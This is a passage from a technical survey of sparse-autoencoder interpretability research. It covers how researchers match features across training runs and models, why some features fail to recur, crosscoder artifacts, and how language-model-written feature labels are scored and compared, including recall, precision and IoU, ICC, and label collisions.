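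Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, checked the cut-off against behaviour, using GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. Among pairs of features with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similar their activations were. They also added the larger SAE's features to the smaller one, one at a time. Features whose highest cosine with any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, because the smaller SAE had lacked them. Features above 0.7 tended to make it worse, because the combined SAE counted the same thing twice. For Gemma 2 2B SAEs, they settled on a cut-off of 0.4, so 0.7 is reasonable for some SAEs but is not a general standard.

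The choice can decide the result. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on small amounts of data and matched each one to a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. These are their figures for Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of inputs:

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder matching choose the same partner | Both cosines also pass 0.7 |
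| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The first column is so much higher because a partner only has to be more similar than the other candidates. If a feature's best cosine is 0.45 and every other candidate is near 0.1, both matchings will easily give the same partner, although the two directions are 63 degrees apart. At 5 million tokens, the average decoder cosine between partners was 0.454. A lower cut-off counts many such pairs as shared. For Qwen3-8B at 5 million tokens, the shared portion was 1.1% at a cut-off of 0.7, 7.3% at 0.5 and 34.2% at 0.3.

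Reconstruction quality approached that of the reference much sooner. Ghosh and colleagues replaced the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's predictive performance survived. On their scale, 1 is the original model and 0 is the model with those activations set to zero. The BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored on average 0.007 below the reference. Two SAEs can therefore preserve the model's performance almost equally well while sharing few features by the 0.7 criterion.

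The researchers also show three matched pairs from SAEs of the older type, which put a price on activity. In each pair, encoder and decoder matching had chosen the same partner:

| Alignment | Feature after 5 million tokens | Partner after 500 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0–0.2 | The word "average" and nearby mathematical or statistical expressions | Mathematical formatting, LaTeX code, subscripts or expressions |
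| 0.4–0.6 | Medical words, particularly about cancer, diseases and research | Mathematical expressions, code snippets, formatting symbols or lists |
| 0.8–1.0 | Comparative adjectives and adverbs, often before "than" or "as" | Comparative adjectives and adverbs, often before "than" or "more" |

Three pairs are too few to show how labels change with alignment, and the labels of the least aligned pair are closer to each other than those of the middle pair. But the three pairs do show that a feature's agreed partner can be a feature for something else entirely.

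The features in the first and third pairs also have the same index number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507, respectively). With at least 16,384 features in each SAE, these matches would be very unlikely if the two had started from unrelated random weights. The runs probably shared their starting weights, so some of the agreement on partners may come from those weights.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, as the data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it and one trained on all of it will converge on the same features. One condition is that the best possible SAE has a unique set of features, apart from their order. If several sets are equally good, two runs may still learn different features, even with more data.

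### Why single features fail to recur

There is evidence that this condition fails for some features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports on 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, each with a different seed and 16,384 features. For every feature $i$ in one SAE, the researchers counted the other SAEs that contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. Dividing this count $X_i$ by the number of other SAEs gives an estimate of the probability that the feature reappears:

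$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. This matching rule is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several features have the same partner.

The proposed explanation is that an unstable feature belongs to a region of activation space that SAEs can divide up in several ways. Consider two sets of three directions:

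$$(1,0,0),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,1)$$

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

All six vectors have length 1, and no vector in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so none match at a cut-off of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so any weighted sum of the first three vectors is also a weighted sum of the second three. If one SAE learns the first set and another learns the second, each feature will look unique to its run even though both runs learned the same subspace.

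The decoder directions in GPT-2 fit this account. The directions of the unstable features effectively filled 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also accurately approximated the unstable sets in other runs. This evidence is weaker than it would be if the unstable directions lay in a plane, because 60% of 768 dimensions is about 460, and even a random subspace of that size captures around 60% of a typical vector's squared length.

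In a cleaner test, the researchers built artificial vectors with 32 entries from 100 known features. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Different training runs recovered the 80 almost every time, but features for the 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. Crowding features into a small subspace is therefore enough to make them unstable. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a language model has the same cause.

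Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in GPT-2 only to about 8%, where it levelled off by 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of SAE had a larger effect. In an SAE that penalised feature activity, with a similar number of active features, only 0.3% were unstable, but it explained 83.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2% for the TopK version. Pooling features from several runs, starting a new SAE from the most reproducible ones and training it briefly also produced a more stable set, at nearly the usual reconstruction quality.

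Unstable features fired less often than stable ones (on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), mattered less to the reconstruction, and more often had labels that described fragments of words. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, although their features' labels could still score well, so a sensible label does not guarantee that a feature will reappear.

The most important features can be an exception. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which a few enormous activation values make one direction account for most of the variance, up to 99.9%. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction with one feature that points along it, or with many that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Different runs tend to find different combinations. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose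 removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAEs, the proportion of the top 50 features that were shared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Across all features, the proportion stayed between 44% and 68%. The dominant direction therefore explains why the top-ranked features fail to recur, but something else must cause most of the ordinary instability.

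### Crowded features recur more often

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that features with many close neighbours tend to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, as we might if instability comes from freedom within a shared region. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m and measured crowding as a feature's average decoder cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded 81.6% of the time. Their baseline, firing frequency, identified the stable feature 61.0% of the time.

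Lim and colleagues tested whether crowding predicts stability only because a densely packed region offers more accidental matches. They applied the same random rotation to all the directions in the second SAE, which preserves the angles between them but destroys any correspondence with the first SAE. Crowding then predicted the closest matches no better than chance.

They also compared the features' activations, because a feature with many close neighbors might have been matched to a nearby direction instead of its true counterpart. The median correlation between activations was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for second-best matches. In this case, comparing weights and comparing activations gave the same matches.

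This finding counts against the idea that crowded features match only because they share a subspace, but is compatible with the subspace account of unstable features. A feature can lie in a small shared subspace without having any close neighbours. The three directions in each set above are at right angles to one another, so they are not crowded, but they still fail to match.

Lim and colleagues point out that their runs all received the data in the same order, which probably makes matching easier. The runs that Paulo and Belrose compared also shared a data order, as did the 96 SAEs for GPT-2. Fully independent runs might share fewer features.

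### Whether SAEs find the basic units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. The differences between SAEs trained from different seeds already cast doubt on uniqueness. By comparing SAEs of different sizes, Leask and colleagues also found evidence against completeness and indivisibility.

Of the 1,536 features in the larger GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768 features. For example, the larger SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest features in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only around 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.589 higher on text where this feature was active than on other text, compared with 0.293 higher for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was missing information, not just representing the same information more coarsely.

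To test whether features can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts with labels such as scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. These decompositions explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. But when a language model was given the labels of a feature's parts, it picked the feature's own label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

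Matching by cosine can mistake a compound feature for one of its parts. A small SAE might have one feature for blue and one for square, while a larger SAE has a feature for blue squares. If the blue and square directions have equal length and are at right angles, and the compound's direction is their sum, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. On decoder cosine alone, the compound would pass the 0.7 test against either part, even though most blue things are not square. With three such parts, the cosine drops to 0.58 and the compound would count as new.

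Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up activation space, without assuming they are a full list of what the model uses.

### Features that seem exclusive to one model

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, often a base model and a version fine-tuned for chat. Each feature has a single activation but two decoder directions, one for each model. To find out what fine-tuning changed, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

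$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

A score near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A score near 1 means the base direction has almost no length, so the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, and a score near 0 means the reverse.

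*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, preliminary work by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, compared base and fine-tuned versions of small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. They found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each version. The interpretable ones in both versions fired in similar contexts, such as text about chatbot behaviour. Based on the weights, these features had no counterpart in the other version, but their firing suggested that they did.

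One possible reason is that fine-tuning slightly changes when a feature fires. Both models might have a feature for refusing a request, but the fine-tuned model's might also respond to details of the user's prompt. A crosscoder feature has only one activation for both models, so it cannot represent this difference, and the crosscoder may learn two exclusive features instead. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, using features that rarely fired in both models at once. They remain unsure how much of the symmetry this explains, partly because an open replication on other models did not find equal numbers.

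*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the training objective can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. In the original crosscoder, the penalty for each feature is its activation times the summed lengths of its two decoder directions. A shared feature with activation $f$ and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $f(1+1) = 2f$. Two exclusive features with the same activation, each with one direction of length 1, have a total penalty of $f + f = 2f$. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only features with a cosine of 1. The penalty can also shrink a feature's base direction to zero when the feature is present in the base model but weaker there.

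Their test for these errors goes back to the activations. For a supposedly chat-only feature $j$, they look for the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$ over many inputs $x$. Least squares gives

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_x f_j(x)^2}.$$

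They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divide the first number by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error separates the two causes. The base model's share appears in the reconstruction if other features have taken it over, and in the error if the penalty has shrunk it away.

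For Gemma 2 2B, the original kind of crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test. With BatchTopK training, most chat-only features passed. That method limits how many features can be active, so a pair of duplicates takes up two places, while a shared feature takes up one. Even a feature that passes may not be new, because the test cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that fine-tuning caused to fire on different inputs.

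### A common starting point

Weights can also make features look more alike than independent training would. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched features across the layers of Gemma 2 without using any input text. Its method, SAE Match, pairs features to minimise the squared distance between their weights. It relies on activations in neighbouring layers having the same coordinates, which they do because each layer adds its output to a running total.

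Squared distance, unlike cosine, depends on the lengths of the vectors, so the choice of scale affects the matching. In these SAEs, a feature fires only above a learned threshold $\theta_i$, and the thresholds grow with the activations from layer to layer. Balagansky and colleagues therefore divided each feature's encoder weights by $\theta_i$ and multiplied its decoder direction by $\theta_i$. This rescaling leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the decoder lengths reflect the size of the activations, and it improved the matches. Using decoder directions alone worked about as well as using both sets of weights, while encoder directions alone did poorly.

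A language model compared the labels of the matched features and rated each pair "same", "maybe" or "different". Almost no pairs in the early layers were rated "same", but the number rose after the tenth layer. Pairs with closer weights were more likely to have similar labels.

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they suspect that the positive results depend on this. With a common seed, feature 500, for example, starts pointing in the same direction in every layer's SAE. If several sets of features would work about equally well, this shared start could lead neighbouring SAEs to learn the same one. The matched features might still respond to the same things, as the labels in later layers suggest, but the match rate would be higher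 than for independently trained SAEs.

The features are less likely to have simply stayed where they started. When Balagansky and colleagues paired features by index number, without any matching, the distances between their weights were large. Measuring how much the common seed contributed would require retraining the SAEs with a different seed for each layer and matching their features again.

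## Checking that a label fits what a feature responds to

A shared label such as "French text" is evidence that two features are alike only if the label is true of both. Researchers can check this against a record of when each feature fires before comparing the features by label.

### How researchers write and score labels

An SAE has too many features for people to describe by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels and a language model also grades them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

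1. Collect up to 15 texts on which the feature is most active.
2. Have a language model read them and write a short label, such as "math expressions".
3. Collect 100 test texts, of which 50 activate the feature at varying strengths and 50 are random texts that don't activate it.
4. Have another copy of the language model read the label and predict, for each test text, whether the feature fires.
5. Count the share of correct predictions. Guessing would score about 0.5.

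The test texts should not include the 15 texts from step 1, or a label that describes something those texts share only by chance could still score well. Some tests are also very small. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, each score came from 14 texts, so one wrong answer lowered it by about 0.07.

Researchers call this kind of score detection. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare it with three others:

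- **Simulation:** the grader predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation with the actual activations.
- **Fuzzing:** the grader sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on the marked tokens.
- **Purity:** the grader rates how well ordinary texts fit the label, and the score measures whether the strongest activations fall on texts that fit.

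Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues added detection and fuzzing a year later as alternatives that take less compute. Simulation and detection became the dominant approaches, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

### Activations, concepts and a score

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that 19 existing evaluations, for images as well as text, have the same three parts:

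- an activation vector $a$, with one entry per probe input for how strongly the feature fires on it
- a concept vector $c$, with one entry per probe input for whether the labelled concept is present
- a formula $s(a, c)$ that compares the two

The evaluations differ in the formula and in the source of $c$, which may be human raters, an annotated dataset or a language model. In simulation, for example, $c$ is the language model's predictions and $s$ is Pearson correlation. Some formulas need yes-or-no entries, so researchers count a feature as firing only when its activation is high enough, such as in the top 5%.

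Their main example has six images, which show a dog, a cat, a dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A feature fires only on the pets, so $a = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$. For the label "dog", $c = (1,0,1,0,0,0)$. The product $a \cdot c$ counts the images with a 1 in both vectors, which here is 2. Two of the formulas are:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{a \cdot c}{\sum_i a_i} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{a \cdot c}{\sum_i c_i}$$

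A third is IoU, calculated as for two features but with the concept in place of the second one. The four candidate labels score as follows:

| Label | Images that fit the label | Fitting images that activate the feature | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pet | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

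The labels "animal" and "pet" both get perfect recall, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" all get perfect precision. Of the three measures, only IoU scores the correct label, "pet", above all the others.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the feature's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it, so recall is the share of the feature's inputs that the label covers, and precision is the share of the label's inputs on which the feature fires. Someone who thinks of the feature as a pet detector would treat the presence of a pet as the truth, which swaps the two names. A 2015 study by Zhou and colleagues, for example, uses "precision" for what is called recall here. IoU is the same either way.

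### Testing the scores themselves

A label can be too narrow, like "dog", or too broad, like "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues built a test of scoring formulas around each error:

- **Missing labels:** take the correct concept vector and change each 1 to 0 with probability one half.
- **Extra labels:** take the correct concept vector and change random 0s to 1s until it has about twice as many 1s.

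Both changes make the label worse, so the score should fall. The researchers recorded how often it fell by more than 0.001, with the formula's full range scaled to 1. They ran the tests in eight settings on real features from vision and language models, and also on idealised features that matched a concept perfectly. A formula passed if its score fell for more than 90% of features in every test.

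Of the 18 formulas, five passed, eleven failed and two gave mixed results. These are the figures for real features:

| Formula | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
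| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. It equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so the two always rank labels in the same order. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for the label's predictions varies. AUC is the chance that the label's prediction is higher for a random input that activates the feature than for a random input that doesn't, counting ties as half. The mean activation difference is the feature's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on the rest.

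Most of the failures come from rare features. Suppose a feature fires on 10 inputs out of 10,000, and a label covers those 10 and 10 others. The label is wrong about only 10 inputs, so its accuracy is 0.999 and its AUC is 0.9995, but its IoU is 0.5. SAE features are mostly rare by design, so accuracy and AUC over all inputs are poor ways to score their labels.

Passing both tests doesn't prove that a formula is good, so Oikarinen and colleagues also used features with known correct labels, mostly neurons in a classifier's final layer. They measured how consistently each formula scored correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Recall scored 0.67. A separate weakness of cosine similarity is that adding the same constant to every activation changes the score. Neurons in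 hidden layers may behave differently from those in the final layer, so this ranking is weaker evidence than the two tests.

### Why the strongest examples are not enough

In one common evaluation, people look at the inputs that activate a feature most and judge whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, because it leaves out inputs that fit the label but don't activate the feature. "Animal" and "picture" would both get perfect scores for the pet feature.

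Adding a small random sample to the strongest inputs often fails to reveal that a label is too broad. Correlation passed the extra-labels test on ordinary samples, but when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones, its success rate fell from 99.9% to 60.3%. If a label wrongly covers an extra 0.2% of inputs, about 95% of random samples of 25 will contain none of those inputs, and in those samples the label will score the same as the correct one.

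Detection tests with equal numbers of activating and random texts have the same problem. Suppose 1% of texts are in French, a tenth of those are legal prose, and a feature fires only on the French legal prose. Fifty random texts that don't activate the feature will include fewer than one French text on average. The label "French text" will therefore score above 0.99 if the grader applies it correctly, even though its IoU with the feature is only 0.1.

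Small exceptions to a label are also easy to miss. *DECODE* (2026) describes a feature that fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". Another feature fired only on "state". Each feature's label was accurate, and an expert noticed the arbitrary boundary only by reading the two features' examples side by side.

One remedy is to keep oversampling strong activations but weight the results by how common each kind of input is. Another is to write new texts that fit the label and run the network on them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels. The site's label for one feature was about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature. Texts written to fit a narrower label, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly.

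Testing a label on new inputs mainly measures precision, so it can miss labels that are too narrow. For instance, if a feature that responds to pets is labelled "dogs", new pictures of dogs would all activate it, and the test wouldn't show that it also responds to other pets. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combining the two into an F1 score.

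### How much scores depend on the set-up

Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

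Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's scores across conditions. By the usual convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. Estimates can come out slightly negative when there is no consistency at all. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
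| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Paraphrasing a label made little difference except in fuzzing, but drawing new examples reordered the features almost completely. This reordering is not visible in the averages, since the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections of texts.

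Some disagreement between collections is legitimate, since a feature for computer code may have little to respond to on Wikipedia. But the scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. A low ICC can also arise when all the labels are about equally good, because there are few consistent differences between them to detect. Whatever the cause of a low ICC, one score from one draw is poor evidence that one feature has a better label than another.

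The researchers recommend repeating the scoring on several draws and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5. The labels stayed similar even when the scores varied widely, so checking the labels' similarity is not a substitute for repeating the scoring.

### Good labels for untrained networks

A label can predict a feature's activity well even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These are transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, which begin by converting each token into a vector called its embedding. The researchers compared several versions of each model:

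- the trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, either including or excluding the embeddings
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared

They sampled 100 features from each SAE, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and test the labels, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, using AUC. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near the chance level of 0.5. Fuzzing is the least reliable of the four scores, according to van der Ben and colleagues, but detection gave similar results.

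The gap between trained and random models was wider at the smallest sizes. This fits a 2023 finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

Randomised networks can score well because they still treat the same word consistently. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "papers", and one from a randomised version fired on "small". Features like these are easy to label correctly. The control scores badly because its tokens don't have consistent vectors for features to respond to.

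Heap and colleagues could separate the trained and random models by measuring how many different tokens a feature responds to. They used entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. $H$ is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models it rose in later layers, while in the randomised models it tended to stay low. Only the trained model had many features with both high entropy and a good label score.

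The result shows that a high average score is not enough evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. The researchers stress that this doesn't rule out SAEs finding something meaningful in trained models. The labels may still be correct. "The word 'papers'" can accurately describe a feature in a random network, and a feature in a trained network could deserve the same label.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* later supported the warning with a random, untrained GPT-2, whose feature labels also scored highly. For the trained GPT-2, the wording of the labels predicted well which features would recur between runs. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy when it saw only their labels.

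Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but randomised part of the SAE. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires, could still learn freely, so the small gap is less surprising than it sounds. When they fixed the encoder directions at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

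Other methods do separate trained from random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE. Its search scored 0.60 to 0.68 on randomly initialised versions of three models and 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained ones. But that test didn't involve written labels.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) is closer to label scoring. It matches SAE features to concepts that people have marked in images and scores the matches by F1. Scores were clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations, but both are easier baselines to beat than a random transformer reading real text, which still preserves the identity of words. The method can only check labels for concepts that someone has already marked.

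## Comparing two features by their labels

Once two features have labels, comparing the labels takes little compute because researchers don't have to run either network again. They can do this even if the features come from models of different sizes. But even when both labels are accurate, researchers can still draw the wrong conclusion about whether the features are the same.

### Measuring how similar two labels are

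One method uses a sentence-embedding model, a network that maps texts with similar meanings to vectors pointing in similar directions. Researchers embed both labels and compute the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Alternatively, they can show both labels to a language model and ask whether they mean the same thing, or ask it to rate how similar their meanings are from 1 to 10.

Either score needs a baseline, because labels often share stock phrases such as "activates on mentions of", which raise the similarity of unrelated labels. Researchers can score many random pairs of labels and set the threshold above the scores of nearly all of them. As with firing overlap, a search through many features needs a stricter threshold, because if 1% of random pairs pass, a search through 16,384 unrelated features will produce about 160 false matches.

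The random pairs should also resemble the pairs under test. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of unstable features' labels but only 11.3% of stable features' labels. Two unrelated unstable features are therefore more likely to share the word than two features drawn from the whole SAE. Labeling the same feature twice, from different example texts, is another useful check. If the two labels typically score 0.7, a threshold of 0.9 would reject genuine matches.

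*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports a test of the embedding method on 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs. Pairs with closer decoder directions tended to have more similar labels, with a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.42. The relation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs, but a correlation of 0.42 leaves room for many exceptions.

### Labels from two training runs

If the same features appear in every training run, researchers can reuse their labels instead of writing new ones for each SAE. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure this consistency. Their score, the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average cosine between the decoder directions of two SAEs after one-to-one matching:

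$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\cos\!\left(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of pairing the $m$ features of one SAE with those of the other, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. A score of 1 means that the two sets of directions are identical apart from order, length and sign. The score is an average, so it can be high even when some features have no counterpart. For example, three pairs with cosines of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 would score 0.8.

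TopK SAEs scored 0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.79 for Gemma 2 2B, while SAEs with a penalty on activity scored 0.47 and 0.57. Paulo and Belrose instead found more shared features in the penalised SAEs. Part of the difference may come from features that almost never fire. Song and colleagues' penalised SAEs for Pythia had many of these, and the average includes them.

To see whether close directions go with similar labels, Song and colleagues matched the features of two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. GPT-4.1 labelled each feature from the 10 texts, out of 100,000, that activated it most strongly. It then rated how similar the two labels in a pair were, from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings of 20 pairs in each range of cosines:

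| Cosine between decoder directions | Matched pairs in this range | Average rating of label similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The relation is strong. Cosines in the lowest range are no higher than chance would produce among this many features, so that range's rating of 1.71 is a rough baseline for unrelated pairs. But the top range contains 83% of all pairs and combines cosines of 0.6 with cosines of 0.99, so we can't tell from the table whether 0.7 is a sensible cut-off. Another limitation is that the same model wrote and rated all the labels. The test also compares pairs from two SAEs of one type, so it doesn't show that types of SAE with a higher PW-MCC have more similar labels.

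Individual pairs don't always follow the trend. Two features with labels about the word "yellow" got a rating of 9, although their cosine was below 0.58.

### One label for many features

Similar labels are weak evidence that two features match if many features could have the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher, reanalysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other.

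The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. According to the experts' notes, some of these fired in algebra, some in scientific text or code, and one mainly on nouns in prepositional phrases. Anyone comparing only the labels would count all 101 as the same feature, even though they did not all respond to the same inputs.

McCann measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature:

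$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

$N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number that have label $a$. Identifying one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits. The labels supply 6.65 of these, and the remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice between about seven equally likely features.

The figures may be higher than they would be for a random sample of features, because the experts seem to have been studying closely related ones. Most of the common labels concern singular and plural forms. McCann expects labels written by language models to repeat at least as often but did not measure this. Some features that share a label may also really represent the same thing, since a model could represent plural nouns in several layers.

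A detection score cannot reveal the problem, because "plural nouns" might predict the activity of all 101 features well. McCann proposes a discrimination score that tests a label against the feature's closest rivals:

1. Find the features whose firing overlaps most with that of the labelled feature.
2. For each rival, collect texts that activate only the labelled feature and texts that activate only the rival.
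3. Show a language model the label and ask how likely the labelled feature is to fire on each text.
4. Count how often a text that activates the labelled feature gets a higher rating than one that activates the rival.

A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight rivals and four pairs of texts for each, the method takes roughly 32 times as much compute as detection. McCann has not yet tried it on real features. Step 2 alone can help decide whether two features are the same. If hardly any texts activate one without the other, the features have nearly the same extension, whatever their labels.

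### Different labels for one feature

The opposite error is to reject a match because the labels use different words. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to label features from their decoder directions alone, without example texts. They compared its labels with those on Neuronpedia, which a language model had written from example texts. In these selected cases, each row is a single feature:

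| What activates the feature most | Neuronpedia's label | Label from the decoder direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The word "forever" | lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever |
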